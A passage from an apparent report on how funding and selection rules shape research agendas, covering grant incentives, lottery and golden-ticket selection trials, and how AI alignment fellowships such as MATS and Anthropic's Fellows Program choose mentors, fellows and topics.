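Here $\sigma$ is the pull of a familiar topic, $\phi$ is the pull of the money, $\alpha$ is a baseline, and $\delta$ captures the effect of competition. More money attracts more competitors, which makes applying less attractive, so leaving out $\delta$ would understate the pull of the money. Comparing $\sigma$ with $\phi$ gives the price of a change of topic, meaning the extra money that would make up for a call being further from a scientist's own work.

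Getting a scientist to move one standard deviation further from their current work takes about a fourfold increase in the grant money they can expect. An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase at $1 million a year, which implies a starting point of about $330,000. Myers illustrates this distance, which an outsider would hardly notice, with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. An unusually close next project would be a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, and an average one would be a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV.

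In the raw data, familiarity with a topic also affects whether researchers apply more than money does. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% of similarity to a call has roughly 100 times the effect on applying that being at the 80th percentile has. Biomedical researchers have practical reasons to stay in their area, since a single piece of equipment can cost more than $100,000 and their years of specialised knowledge would lose value if they moved.

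The NIH already pays part of the cost of getting scientists to change direction. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2023), show that applications to targeted calls are further from the applicants' past work than open applications, but are more likely to win and bring larger awards. The published abstract of *The Elasticity of Science* suggests that more productive scientists may more than make up for the extra cost of targeted research.

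Accounts differ on whether the change lasts. According to Myers's slides, winners' changes of direction persist. Mancuso and Broström, describing the same study, say that winners moved towards the call more than losers did but that the effect faded after about five years. They suggest possible reasons why the Swedish winners in their own study didn't move even that far, including the different setting, the concentration on medicine and a different way of measuring similarity.

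The two studies agree more than their main findings suggest. In Myers's data, most people who answer a call already work near its subject, and in the Swedish data applicants then move a little closer to it. Neither study suggests that a call can move large numbers of established scientists to a new subject. A funder that wants people on a new subject will usually find it cheaper to choose newcomers, and much of its influence will therefore come from selecting people, even if it sees this as steering them.

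High switching costs also have an advantage. Myers's slides describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which scientists crowd into whichever technology is profitable now. An alternative may become profitable later, but by then someone else may have surpassed their early work on it, so fewer scientists choose it than would be best for society. If moving is expensive, some people stay in the unfashionable area, and the field still has them when demand changes. Stubborn researchers played a similar role in Zollman's model of stomach ulcer research.

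Topics can also open up without new money. Myers cites research by Azoulay and colleagues, who found that when a prominent scientist dies early, researchers from neighbouring fields move into that scientist's field. One possible reason is that the field has lost a gatekeeper. If so, a funder worried that a field is too narrow could look first at who sits on its panels and whose approval newcomers need.

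### Long support for people

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, funds biomedical scientists rather than specific projects and lets them change what they work on. Its appointments lasted five years when Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso studied them in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). The first review was fairly lenient, and scientists who failed it received temporary funding to wind down their work. NIH project grants were shorter, specified the work in advance and were harder to renew after a failure.

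Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH grants. They weighted the second group so that its earlier record resembled the first group's. The Howard Hughes investigators went on to publish 39% more papers than expected, and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. They also published more papers that hardly anybody cited, as one would expect if they were taking more risks. Indexers described their work with more novel terms, which overlapped less with the terms for their earlier papers.

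The Howard Hughes awards provide some of the best evidence that funding people rather than projects can widen what scientists study. We can't tell from it which feature of the awards had this effect, because they were larger and longer and came with fewer conditions. The institute was also looking for daring people. If its reviewers could see that someone was about to try something new before any paper revealed it, then part of the apparent effect is selection.

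Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to isolate the effects of a grant's length and size. They surveyed professors at about 150 American research universities and asked each to imagine receiving a grant, with the amount and duration set at random. Nobody had applied for the grant, so differences in who wanted it could not affect the answers. The professors then chose from five options for how it would change their work, including taking on riskier projects, working faster and moving away from their current research.

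Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks, but they made all professors less concerned with speed. Larger grants made professors more likely to expand their existing work, while smaller grants were associated with exploring less related topics. All these effects were small. A realistic 15–30% change in a grant's size or length altered the chance of choosing a given strategy by 1 or 2 percentage points.

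The answers were predictions about a hypothetical grant, and people may not know how they would behave with a real one. The tenure result still matters here because most fellows don't have tenure. A fellow who must find a job in three years has good reason to do something safe, however generous the fellowship. The Howard Hughes investigators were under far less of this pressure. A realistic prospect of a post at the end might therefore encourage bolder work more than extending a fellowship from two years to three.

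Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design matters mainly by affecting who wants the grant. The average professor would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year of funding, and valued a 1% increase in money nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in time. Researchers with expensive laboratories and those less averse to risk cared most about money. So a funder that offered long, modest awards to encourage boldness would tend to attract more cautious researchers and people whose work needs little equipment. An ordinary fellowship, which mainly pays a salary, is this kind of award. It could tilt a field towards theory and desk work by changing who applies, even before a panel reads the proposals.

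### The Yellow Berets

Fellowships could also shape a field's agenda more slowly, by teaching people a way of working that they keep. Doctors who trained at the NIH during the Vietnam War, nicknamed "Yellow Berets" by their critics, provide a test of this. Service at the NIH counted as an alternative to being drafted into the army, so its training programme attracted many more young doctors than it could take.

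Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2021), in *Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, followed 3,075 medical graduates who applied to train at the NIH between 1965 and 1975. They compared those who trained there with applicants who passed the first round of screening but didn't get a place, adjusting for differences in their records. The trainees were twice as likely to take a research-focused job afterwards, and they published more and won more grants throughout their careers.

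The trainees also differed in their style of research, which remained "translational", meaning that they worked back and forth between laboratory findings and patients' diseases. Many later ran departments of academic medicine, where their training became an informal model for the next generation of doctors who did research. A stay of two or three years thus influenced the profession's work for decades, without renewal conditions or later calls for proposals.

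The comparison depends on the researchers having accounted for everything the NIH's selectors could see. Interviewers who preferred doctors with translational interests would produce some of the same pattern. The draft also made the applicants unusual. Some applied mainly to avoid being sent to war and might otherwise never have done research, so the programme had more room to change them than it would with most fellows, who apply because they already want a scientific career.

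This study is the most relevant one for a mentor-based programme in a young field, and it can support either side of the argument about breadth. Translational research was a valuable addition to medicine, and the NIH had many laboratories. But if a new field's fellows all train with the same three supervisors, they will pick up those three people's habits in the same way, and their later freedom will do little to undo it.

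### Three early-career schemes

A scheme's rules strongly affect how widely it spreads its awards. *Applying Machine Learning to Evaluate and Compare Research Grant Programmes* (2018) compared three prestigious awards for young life scientists: the NIH's New Innovator Award, the European Research Council's Starting Grant and the fellowship of Singapore's National Research Foundation. Because each agency classifies research differently, the study trained a program to sort one agency's projects into another's categories, which put all three on the same list of topics.

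The American and Singaporean schemes concentrated on selected parts of the life sciences, while the European scheme spread its money evenly by design. Fixing the allocation in advance limits how far reviewers' preferences can move money between areas, as with the Swedish Medical Research Council's 11 committees.

Spreading money evenly may lead a funder to choose weaker scientists. Among scientists working in the same areas, citations grew faster for the American and Singaporean winners than for the European ones, and so did publications, though the difference was smaller. The study interprets this as a sign that the two concentrated schemes chose better people, since the comparison removes any advantage from funding highly cited subjects. But the winners also worked in different countries, with different laboratories and sources of later funding, so the comparison does not show that the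 European scheme would have picked stronger scientists if it had spread its money less evenly.

### American graduate fellowships since 2025

The US National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship is closer to pure person-based selection than any of these. It pays for three years of support for doctoral students, who can take it to any eligible American university and change their research plans after they arrive. In 2024 it made about 2,000 awards across the sciences and engineering.

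In April 2025 the foundation made only 1,000 offers. In June it made 500 more, to applicants who had received honourable mentions in the same competition. The second batch favoured computing and the physical sciences over the life sciences. All 500 had passed the same review, so the difference between the two batches reflects the foundation's priorities more than the applicants' quality. In its 2020 call for applications, the foundation had already promised to fund every field but put special emphasis on artificial intelligence, quantum information science and computationally intensive research.

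For its 2026 fellowships, the foundation stopped accepting applications from second-year doctoral students. The rule doesn't mention any subject, but it may still affect the mix of subjects that fellows study. Undergraduates and first-year doctoral students have had less time to settle on a problem or publish, so reviewers have to rely more on their undergraduate research and references. That would put students from fields and colleges where undergraduates seldom do research at a disadvantage.

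How far this changes the agenda depends on what happens to the students who miss out. Many will still earn doctorates with money from a supervisor's grant or a university. Losing a portable fellowship moves them from person-based to mentor-based funding, so they will probably work on the supervisor's problem instead of their own. Counting fellowships by field would show the tilt towards computing, but it would not show when a biology student stays in biology and gives up an unusual question.

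### What evaluations count

Funders could learn more about such effects by measuring them, but most evaluations of fellowships and grants focus on whether winners did well. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Markey Scholars Program* (2006) judged the scholars, young biomedical scientists funded by an American charity, by such things as publications, citations, grants and academic posts. These measures suit a charity that wanted to launch careers, but the results could have looked just as good if every scholar had worked on the same protein.

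When Mancuso and Broström reviewed the research on grants, they found studies of how grants affect productivity, citations, collaboration and patents, but none that had followed both winners and losers to see whether they moved towards the topic of a call. Studies that compare targeted with open funding often report other outcomes. Carayol and Lanoë (2017), for example, found that French scientists with grants for set themes widened their circle of co-authors more than those with open grants did, while the papers of those with open grants had more impact. Working with new people may lead scientists to new subjects, but it does not show that their subjects have changed.

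The missing measurements would not be hard to make. The Swedish study used the text of each call, a list of winning and losing applicants, and the titles and abstracts of their papers. With similar data, a fellowship programme could check after five years whether its fellows' research had converged more than that of the applicants it turned down.

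## Trials of lotteries and other selection rules

In 2019 the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), the country's main public research funder, told applicants for its postdoctoral fellowships, which pay for two years in a research group abroad, that it might choose some of them by lot. SNSF (2019) explained that a panel can end up with a few applications of equal quality and no way to choose between them. In *Research Funding*, Fang and Casadevall (2016) had proposed such a "modified lottery" for grants, arguing that panels can identify good proposals but can't rank them reliably.

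Several funders have tried lotteries and other unusual selection rules. They have mostly measured who applies, who wins and what the process costs. Few have recorded whether the research became bolder or more varied, although many adopted the rules partly in the hope that it would.

### How the Swiss draw works

The Swiss procedure has four steps:

1. Two members of a panel score each application from 1 to 6.
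2. The panel funds the applications with the best scores and rejects those with the worst.
3. The whole panel discusses and scores the applications in between.
4. The foundation ranks this middle group. It funds the applications clearly above the funding line, rejects those clearly below it, and draws lots among those too close to the line to call.

At first, panels judged for themselves which applications were too close to call. In 2022 the SNSF introduced a statistical test, according to the Center for Reproducible Science's *Rethinking the research funding allocation process*. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), some of whom worked for the foundation, set out the method in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*. It treats each score as a sum:

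$$\text{score} = \text{overall average} + \text{quality of application} + \text{generosity of reviewer} + \text{noise}$$

The model estimates each reviewer's generosity from all their scores and corrects for it. It then calculates the chance that each application is better than each of the others. An application's expected rank is 1 plus the sum of its rivals' chances of being better. If three rivals have chances of 90%, 50% and 20%, the expected rank is 1 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 2.6.

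The model also gives a range that has an even chance of containing the application's true rank. The funding line is the expected rank of the last application the budget would cover, and any application whose range includes the line goes into the draw. Heyard and colleagues tried this on the fellowship call of February 2020:

| Panel | Applications | Middle group | Places left | Applications in the draw |
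|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 23 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Social sciences | 38 | 18 | 7 | 0 |
| Biology | 35 | 18 | 8 | 0 |
| Medicine | 35 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 50 | 18 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 181 | 79 | 32 | 8 |

Only four of the 32 places depended on the draw. Heyard and colleagues call the choice of an even chance as the standard political, because lotteries are controversial and the foundation wanted small draws. A stricter standard, such as a 95% chance, would have sent more applications to the draw. Reviewers agreed much less about the middle group (reliability between 0.31 and 0.50) than panels did when scoring every project grant in another competition (0.82 or more), partly because the middle group excluded the easy cases.

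In 2021 the SNSF allowed draws in all its schemes, but panels rarely use them. When Horizons published *An almost fair system under stress*, draws had decided 4.5% of project applications. The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, which pays for foreign researchers to work in Germany, used a similar rule for fellowships in 2020. Its committees removed the weak applications, approved 149 and then chose 17 of the remaining 33 at random, according to Research Professional News' *Alexander von Humboldt Foundation adopted randomised process for whittling down applications*.

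Drawing lots for only the last few places can hardly change a research agenda. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 places, half from approach A and half from approach B, and the panel scores A's applicants slightly higher on average (by 0.29 standard deviations, if the scores follow a bell curve). The 20 highest scorers will include about 12 from A and 8 from B, which is the 1.5-to-1 preference in the earlier model of a growing field. If the panel instead rejects only the weakest 40 and draws all 20 fellows from the rest, the pool will hold about 33 people from A and 27 from B, and the fellows will include, on average, 11 from A and 9 from B. A lottery with this generous threshold removes about half of the tilt toward A, and the rest remains because the panel's preference also affects who passes the threshold.

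### Volkswagen's "Experiment!"

The Volkswagen Foundation, a large German research charity, gave the draw a bigger role. From 2013 to 2021 its "Experiment!" scheme paid up to €120,000 for risky ideas in the natural sciences, engineering and life sciences. *Riskante Forschung und teilrandomisierte Begutachtungsverfahren* (Röbbecke and Simon, 2023), a study the foundation commissioned, describes the scheme. Applicants sent three pages without their names, and a small jury of generalists judged them. Until 2016 the jury picked every winner. From 2017 it picked about half, and the foundation drew the rest by lot from all the proposals the jury thought good enough.

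Much of the selection happened before the draw. In the 2017 round, according to the Volkswagen Foundation, 594 people applied and 119 made the shortlist. The jury approved 17 directly, and 85 applications entered the draw. Staff had made the shortlist by checking whether applications met the formal rules and fitted the programme, so an unusual topic they had rejected could not enter the draw.

DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), a report from an international campaign to reform research assessment, says that more minority subjects won funding after the scheme introduced a lottery, while the mix of applicants stayed much the same. This is rare evidence that a lottery can widen the range of topics, but DORA gives no figures. The scheme also grew, from 67 awards in its four jury-only rounds to 99 in the next three, and doubling the awards in each round would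 reach more subjects under almost any selection rule.

The share of winners who were women rose from one in six to one in four. In *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, Knoke attributes the rise to the draw helping early-career researchers, more of whom are women. Röbbecke and Simon's survey of winners has the same proportions, with 8 women among 48 winners before the change and 19 among 75 after it, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

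The foundation also compared the jury's choices with the lottery's, and 60% of each group had published. This is reassuring given critics' worries about quality, but each group had fewer than 60 projects, so a gap of up to about 18 percentage points could have gone undetected. In the survey, 78% of winners expected lotteries to bring more varied topics and methods, and 70% saw a danger of lower-quality projects.

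In 2013, before any of these funders, New Zealand's Health Research Council began using a lottery for its Explorer Grants, which support potentially transformative health research. Heyard and colleagues cite a survey in which most applicants accepted random selection. Acceptance helps a funder keep attracting applicants, but it is not evidence that the grants have changed what researchers in New Zealand study.

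### The British Academy's larger draw

The British Academy, which covers the humanities and social sciences, has run the biggest of these trials. Since 2022 its Fellows have checked whether applications for grants of up to £10,000 are good enough, and a draw has chosen the winners from the roughly 60% that pass. Applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), and the trial has been extended to 2028.

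To check whether the lottery caused the rise, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowships that had not changed their rules. In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, they report about 500 extra applicants a year, from leading research universities and others alike. Asian and British Asian researchers accounted for a disproportionate share of the increase. (Emond works for the Academy.)

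Asian and British Asian researchers' share of applications rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. The gap between the two shares was two percentage points both before and after the change, so the winners changed mainly because the applicants did. Non-white researchers as a whole went from 25% of applicants and 19% of winners to 35% of applicants and 34% of winners, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). The narrower gap suggests that the draw itself helped too. Hetan Shah, the Academy's chief executive, told the newspaper that he had not expected the "signalling effect", by which people who had previously ruled themselves out began to apply.

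If announcing a lottery attracts people who thought the funder wasn't interested in them, it could do more for a young field than the earlier models suggest. In those models, a lottery can stop a field from drifting towards one approach but can't reverse the drift, because applicants mirror the field. But the Academy's evidence is about applicants' backgrounds, not their research topics. Shah says that ideas which "go against the stream" now have a better chance, and Thomas and colleagues see potential for a greater "diversity of ideas", but neither counts topics to support this.

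The mix of winning institutions changed less than the British Academy's announcements imply. Over three years, the share of awards going to independent researchers or to institutions outside Oxford, Cambridge and London rose only from 85% to 87%. The Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) named several institutions that had never won before, but any large random draw will include a few newcomers.

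The extra applicants also have a cost. Unless the budget grew as well, an applicant's chance of winning fell by about 40%.

### Drawing lots before anyone reads the proposals

For its 2024 Freiraum programme, a German foundation that funds new ideas in university teaching held a lottery before peer review. It received 6,033 entries of up to 1,500 characters each, drew 500 at random, invited full proposals from those applicants, and funded 152 after review.

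Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimate that the process cost €4.2 million in working time, compared with €13.1 million if everyone willing to write a full proposal had done so. The second figure is rough because it comes from a simulation based on applicants' own estimates of their time and of how likely they were to go ahead. Applicants and their colleagues reported spending about 11 hours on each short entry. At that rate, the 6,033 entries took about twice as long in total as the 461 full proposals.

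Women's share of awards rose from 38% in 2022 to 47% in 2023 and 2024. But the 2022 round was first come, first served, which may have favoured people with time to write quickly. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a lottery is fairer than ordinary peer review. Applicants split almost evenly on whether they preferred the new system.

A lottery held before review gives every proposal the same chance of reaching the reviewers, whatever its topic. The reviewers then apply their preferences in full to the remaining proposals, so a 1.5-to-1 preference for one topic over another stays at 1.5 to 1. This kind of lottery saves time, but it broadens the research agenda only if it changes who applies.

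### Golden tickets and anonymous review

Denmark's Villum Foundation still uses reviewers in its Villum Experiment programme, but it hides applicants' identities from them and gives each reviewer more power to get a proposal funded. The programme gives 1–2 million Danish kroner for up to two years to unconventional ideas in science and engineering. According to the foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process*, three reviewers rate each proposal independently. Each reviewer can also award one golden ticket, and the foundation tries to fund every proposal that receives one. Staff and advisers look at applicants' CVs only at the end, when they can disqualify an applicant but not change the ranking.

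A golden ticket helps a proposal that one reviewer loves and the others don't. If proposals are ranked by average score, one with scores of 10, 4 and 4 loses to one with three 7s. The Villum Foundation argues that panels seeking consensus may exclude breakthrough ideas that look unripe or naive at first. Feliciani, in *Wildcard in the review panel*, also suggests golden tickets for niche or interdisciplinary proposals.

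Golden tickets widen the agenda only if reviewers have different tastes. If all six members of a panel come from approach A, all six tickets may well go to A. A reviewer could also use a ticket for a former student, so there is good reason to combine tickets with anonymity. There is also little evidence that split panels signal hidden quality, since the study of American grants described earlier found that disagreement made no difference to citations. Regranting, which some AI safety funders use, goes further than golden tickets by giving one person a whole budget.

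Anonymous review hides the applicant's name but not the topic. In *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review*, Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider (2025) studied 2,041 applications to the Villum programme and found that women still had a slightly lower success rate, mostly in the life sciences. The gap disappeared once they adjusted for field and experience, so it probably reflected who was in each field rather than reviewers' attitudes to women.

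Nobody yet knows whether the programme funds bolder research. The Villum Foundation said it would take some years to find out, and gave a grant for the study described in Aarhus University's *A study of the influence of blind peer review*.

### Applicants as reviewers

In distributed review, applicants judge some of each other's applications. The Volkswagen Foundation tried this in 2024 in "Open Up", a call for the humanities and social sciences, mainly to solve a shortage of reviewers. If every applicant reads eight proposals, every proposal gets eight reviews, however many people apply. An ordinary panel judged the same applications, and the foundation promised to fund both the panel's and the applicants' choices, according to *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation*.

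Distributed review could affect the breadth of research because it replaces the tastes of a few senior people with those of the applicants. This would help a field whose newcomers are more varied than its leaders, but do little where most applicants already share an approach. Applicants also have a reason to mark down their closest rivals. Funders can limit this by not asking people to judge proposals on their own topic, but then reviewers know less about what they are reading.

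### The case against lotteries

At a Volkswagen conference in 2022, several researchers argued that scientific quality must decide who gets money and that lotteries make funding arbitrary. This is a good argument against a pure lottery, since panels do better than chance at spotting weak applications, but a much weaker one against a draw among proposals of similar quality. Heyard and colleagues cite an estimate that reliably detecting small differences would take 100 or more reviewers per proposal, so an ordinary panel's choice between similar proposals is also partly luck.

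Roumbanis objects that partial lotteries can't do much about wasted time or experts' biases, and the evidence supports his point about time. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites an Australian estimate that applicants bear about 85% of the costs of competitive funding and reviewers only about 10%. A draw after peer review can save only part of the reviewers' 10%. A draw before full proposals reduces applicants' costs, but it may also lose an effect seen in the Swedish calls, where applicants who failed moved towards the funder's subject as much as those who won, possibly because writing a proposal made them think about it.

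Lotteries could also make awards less useful to winners. In Röbbecke and Simon's survey, 53% of winners thought winning by lot might bring less prestige. Employers in a young field often rely on fellowships to judge candidates, so a fellow chosen by lot might find it harder to get a job. But universities would also have less reason to copy one funder's taste. The Volkswagen winners seem to have suffered little, but Simon thinks this was due to the foundation's reputation and a less well-known funder's lottery might have been received differently.

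### Funders as experimenters

Azoulay and Li recommend that funders run randomised controlled experiments on their own practices and use the results to decide which to adopt or abandon. They observe that researchers have tended to treat the grant system as a fixed background to science, and have studied it less than patents or prizes.

Lotteries allow some of these experiments at almost no extra cost. Casadevall and Fang (2016) point out in *Reply to "Funding by Lottery"* that lotteries create new opportunities to study how funding affects researchers. When the Humboldt Foundation drew 17 of 33 applicants, the 16 who missed out differed from the winners only by chance. Tracking both groups' research topics for five years would show whether the fellowship changed what people studied. One round of that size is too small for this, but the British Academy has more than 600 applicants in each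 draw.

Comparing selection rules is harder. A funder testing whether a lottery would reduce approach A's share of its fellows from 60% to 50% would need about 385 fellows under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A programme with 20 places a year would take more than 38 years to recruit that many, so small funders would have to run the trial jointly and pool their results.

A small funder can still learn something by itself if it asks the panel to rank everyone who passes the threshold, seals the ranking and then holds the draw. Comparing the topics of the panel's top 20 with those of the whole pool would show which topics the panel prefers, and the evidence would build up each year whoever won. However, the panel would still have to rank the applicants, which is work the lottery was meant to avoid.

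### Twenty places or several hundred applicants

A threshold followed by a draw works for a programme of almost any size. With 100 applicants for 20 places, a funder could accept five outright, reject 40 and draw the other 15 fellows from the remaining 55. But the results of small draws vary a lot. If a funder draws all 20 fellows from a pool of 33 people who take approach A and 27 who take approach B, the number from A will usually be between 8 and 14. Drawing separately for each approach would remove this variation, though the funder would have to list the approaches in advance and keep some places for people who fit none of them.

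Golden tickets also suit a small programme. CoARA's *Wildcard in the review panel*, a catalogue entry from a coalition for reforming research assessment, requires only that each reviewer read more than two applications and that the call can fund several. Five reviewers with one ticket each could decide up to five of 20 awards, so the funder would need to choose reviewers who disagree about what matters.

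Anonymous review is poorly suited to small fellowship programmes, because a panel that selects people for their promise needs to know what they have done. In a field of 60 people, reviewers will often recognise the author of a proposal anyway. Anonymous review makes more sense for small project grants, where the idea matters more than the applicant's record. Distributed review needs a large enough pool to avoid having friends and close rivals review each other's proposals, which is difficult when most applicants trained with the same few supervisors.

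Drawing lots before review makes sense only when there are too many applications to review. Freiraum eliminated more than nine in ten entries by lot because it had thousands of them. A fellowship with 100 applicants could read every application. If it drew 60 to read, it would on average reject four of its ten strongest candidates unread.

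## How alignment fellowships choose people, and which topics result

Alignment research is small enough for a few fellowship programmes to change its make-up within years. It is part of AI safety, which also covers the security and governance of AI systems. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety has the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff, up from an estimated 300 in 2022. MATS, the largest fellowship, took 87 fellows in winter 2026 and 120 that summer, together equal to about a third of those 600. Some of them work on governance and some will leave the field, but other programmes add more fellows. At this rate of entry, the earlier model of a growing field implies that even a mild preference among selectors could matter within a few rounds.

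### MATS and its mentors

MATS is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that places fellows with established researchers for 10 to 12 weeks. Each mentor or group of mentors runs a "stream" with its own research agenda and ranks the people who apply to it. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel, and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. Fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, and about 80% of those who apply get it, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

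Mentors set most of the agenda, so the main decision is who becomes a mentor. For its winter 2025 cohort, MATS received 87 applications from prospective mentors, who asked for 223 fellows in total, but it had room for about 80. Its staff listed about 100 possible advisers and invited 30, of whom 12 joined. The advisers rated the mentors, the mentors chose the fellows, and the fellows often chose their projects. MATS calls this a "chain of trust". It accepted mentors whose ratings averaged at least 7 out of 10, then added some rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly to offset its advisers' biases.

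By diversity, MATS largely meant less interpretability. After the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS had said it would move away from "such a large interpretability dominance". These are the results a year later:

| Track | Mentors who applied | Mentors accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
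| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Total | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 |
| Effective number of tracks | 4.8 | 4.7 | | 4.4 |

("Agency" is MATS's label for theoretical work on agents. It includes cooperative AI, which also has a dedicated foundation.)

Mentors in oversight and control were about twice as likely to be accepted as those in interpretability, a stronger preference than the 1.5 to 1 in the earlier model. MATS favored them on purpose, to broaden the cohort. Yet the effective number of tracks fell, because oversight and control replaced interpretability as the largest track. MATS also gave interpretability mentors an average of 2.6 fellows each, compared with 1.3 for governance mentors. The fall in the effective number of tracks is small, since 77 fellows drawn at random from the same mix of tracks as the mentor applications would average about 4.6 effective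 tracks. Favoring oversight and control may even have broadened the field as a whole, if interpretability was already crowded elsewhere.

Six of the 12 advisers worked on control or red-teaming, six on interpretability and one on agent foundations, with some counted in more than one category. One reader objected that such totals gave outsiders no way to audit the chain, and MATS then named ten of the advisers. They included Neel Nanda, who has supervised about 60 MATS fellows, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an evaluations organisation. MATS alumni founded Apollo, and in a testimonial quoted by MATS's co-director, Ryan Kidd, Hobbhahn says it almost certainly would not exist without MATS. Advisers had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored their ratings of themselves. But Hobbhahn, one of the programme's successes, was already helping to choose its next mentors,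 as the economists on the Russell Sage Roundtable chose their own successors.

### How 2,203 applicants became 126 offers

In the summer 2026 round, 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers, or 5.7%, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short, and language models then scored the others against written criteria. The best-scoring applicants could apply to particular streams, whose mentors ranked them. On the empirical track, by far the largest, the score was:

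$$\text{score} = 0.50\,R + 0.35\,T + 0.15\,S$$

$R$ stands for research skills, $T$ for technical execution and $S$ for soft skills. Machine-learning engineering made up half of $T$, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. MATS multiplied $R$ by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the chosen streams, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.6 if it was distant.

An applicant from a distant subject with full marks on every part therefore scores 0.50 × 0.6 + 0.35 + 0.15, or 80% of the maximum. Someone already working in the area gets the same total with 80% on each part. This rewards continuity much more openly than the Sloan Foundation's panels did. It makes sense for a fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks, which leaves little time to learn a subject, but it puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

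Applicants to MATS could tick several tracks. Among the 76% who ticked the empirical one, 6.4% received offers, about 1.7 times the 3.7% rate for everyone else. This doesn't prove that mentors preferred empirical researchers, since the number of places depends on which mentors MATS has already accepted, and the empirical applicants may have been stronger. Most of the tilt toward empirical work was already present among applicants, 76% of whom were interested in it, compared with 85% of those who received offers.

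MATS (2026) also compared earlier cohorts' applications with their mentors' later ratings. All the information in an application explained at most about a quarter of the differences between fellows' ratings. In three consecutive cohorts, scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. A test like this can tilt a programme towards software engineers without giving it better fellows. References from AI safety organisations were more strongly linked to selection than other kinds of reference, which favours applicants the field already knows.

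Some fellows also end up on topics they didn't put first. According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, of the 90 fellows who accepted places in summer 2026 and joined a stream on their own ranked list, 40 got their first choice and 24 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower. Their freedom to choose a project within the stream then depends on the mentor. MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists a cybersecurity stream whose mentors assign the project direction and a biosecurity stream whose mentor offers wide latitude, even for ideas the mentor has not considered.

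### Fellowships at AI companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began its Fellows Program as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, saying it wanted to speed up work on its safety priorities and bring in diverse perspectives. Anthropic says more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. They work for four months on questions in line with the company's research priorities. Mentors pitch projects, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. The pay reported in Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* comes to about $16,700 a month, more than two and a half times the MATS stipend, though MATS also covers housing and meals. Fellows also get about $15,000 a month for computing.

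Anthropic's fellowship doesn't require a doctorate, publications or experience in machine learning, but it selects topics more narrowly than people because the projects come from the company's own staff. Over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of fellows in past cohorts later joined the company. The programme therefore also works as a long job trial, which gives mentors a reason to favour people their teams would like to hire.

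Anthropic also influences MATS. In summer 2026 a group of MATS mentors called the "megastream" shared one application form, and Anthropic ran the session at which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitched projects. By autumn MATS was calling the group the "Anthropic Stream". It covers control, scalable oversight, model organisms, model internals, model welfare and security, almost exactly the same topics as Anthropic's own fellowship. People who apply to both programmes therefore go through two selection processes for much the same research agenda.

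OpenAI's pilot Safety Fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027. OpenAI (2026) names safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations, privacy, agentic oversight and severe misuse among its priority areas. Choosing fellows to match these areas is selection for programme fit, although the list is broad and open-ended. The company invites social scientists and privacy specialists, whom the other programmes seldom mention. It says it particularly wants "empirically grounded" work, so the fellowship is broader in subject than in method. Each fellow must produce something substantial, such as a paper or dataset, in under five months.

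Doctoral fellowships give people more time. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, selects and supports PhD students whose research aims to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe for humanity, but they work for years with university supervisors whom the institute didn't appoint. The Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship, which began in 2018, came closer to person-based selection. It backed a few promising doctoral students in machine learning each year and didn't tie them to a set project. The newer programmes that have since overtaken it are shorter and rely far more on mentors.

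### One funder behind many programmes

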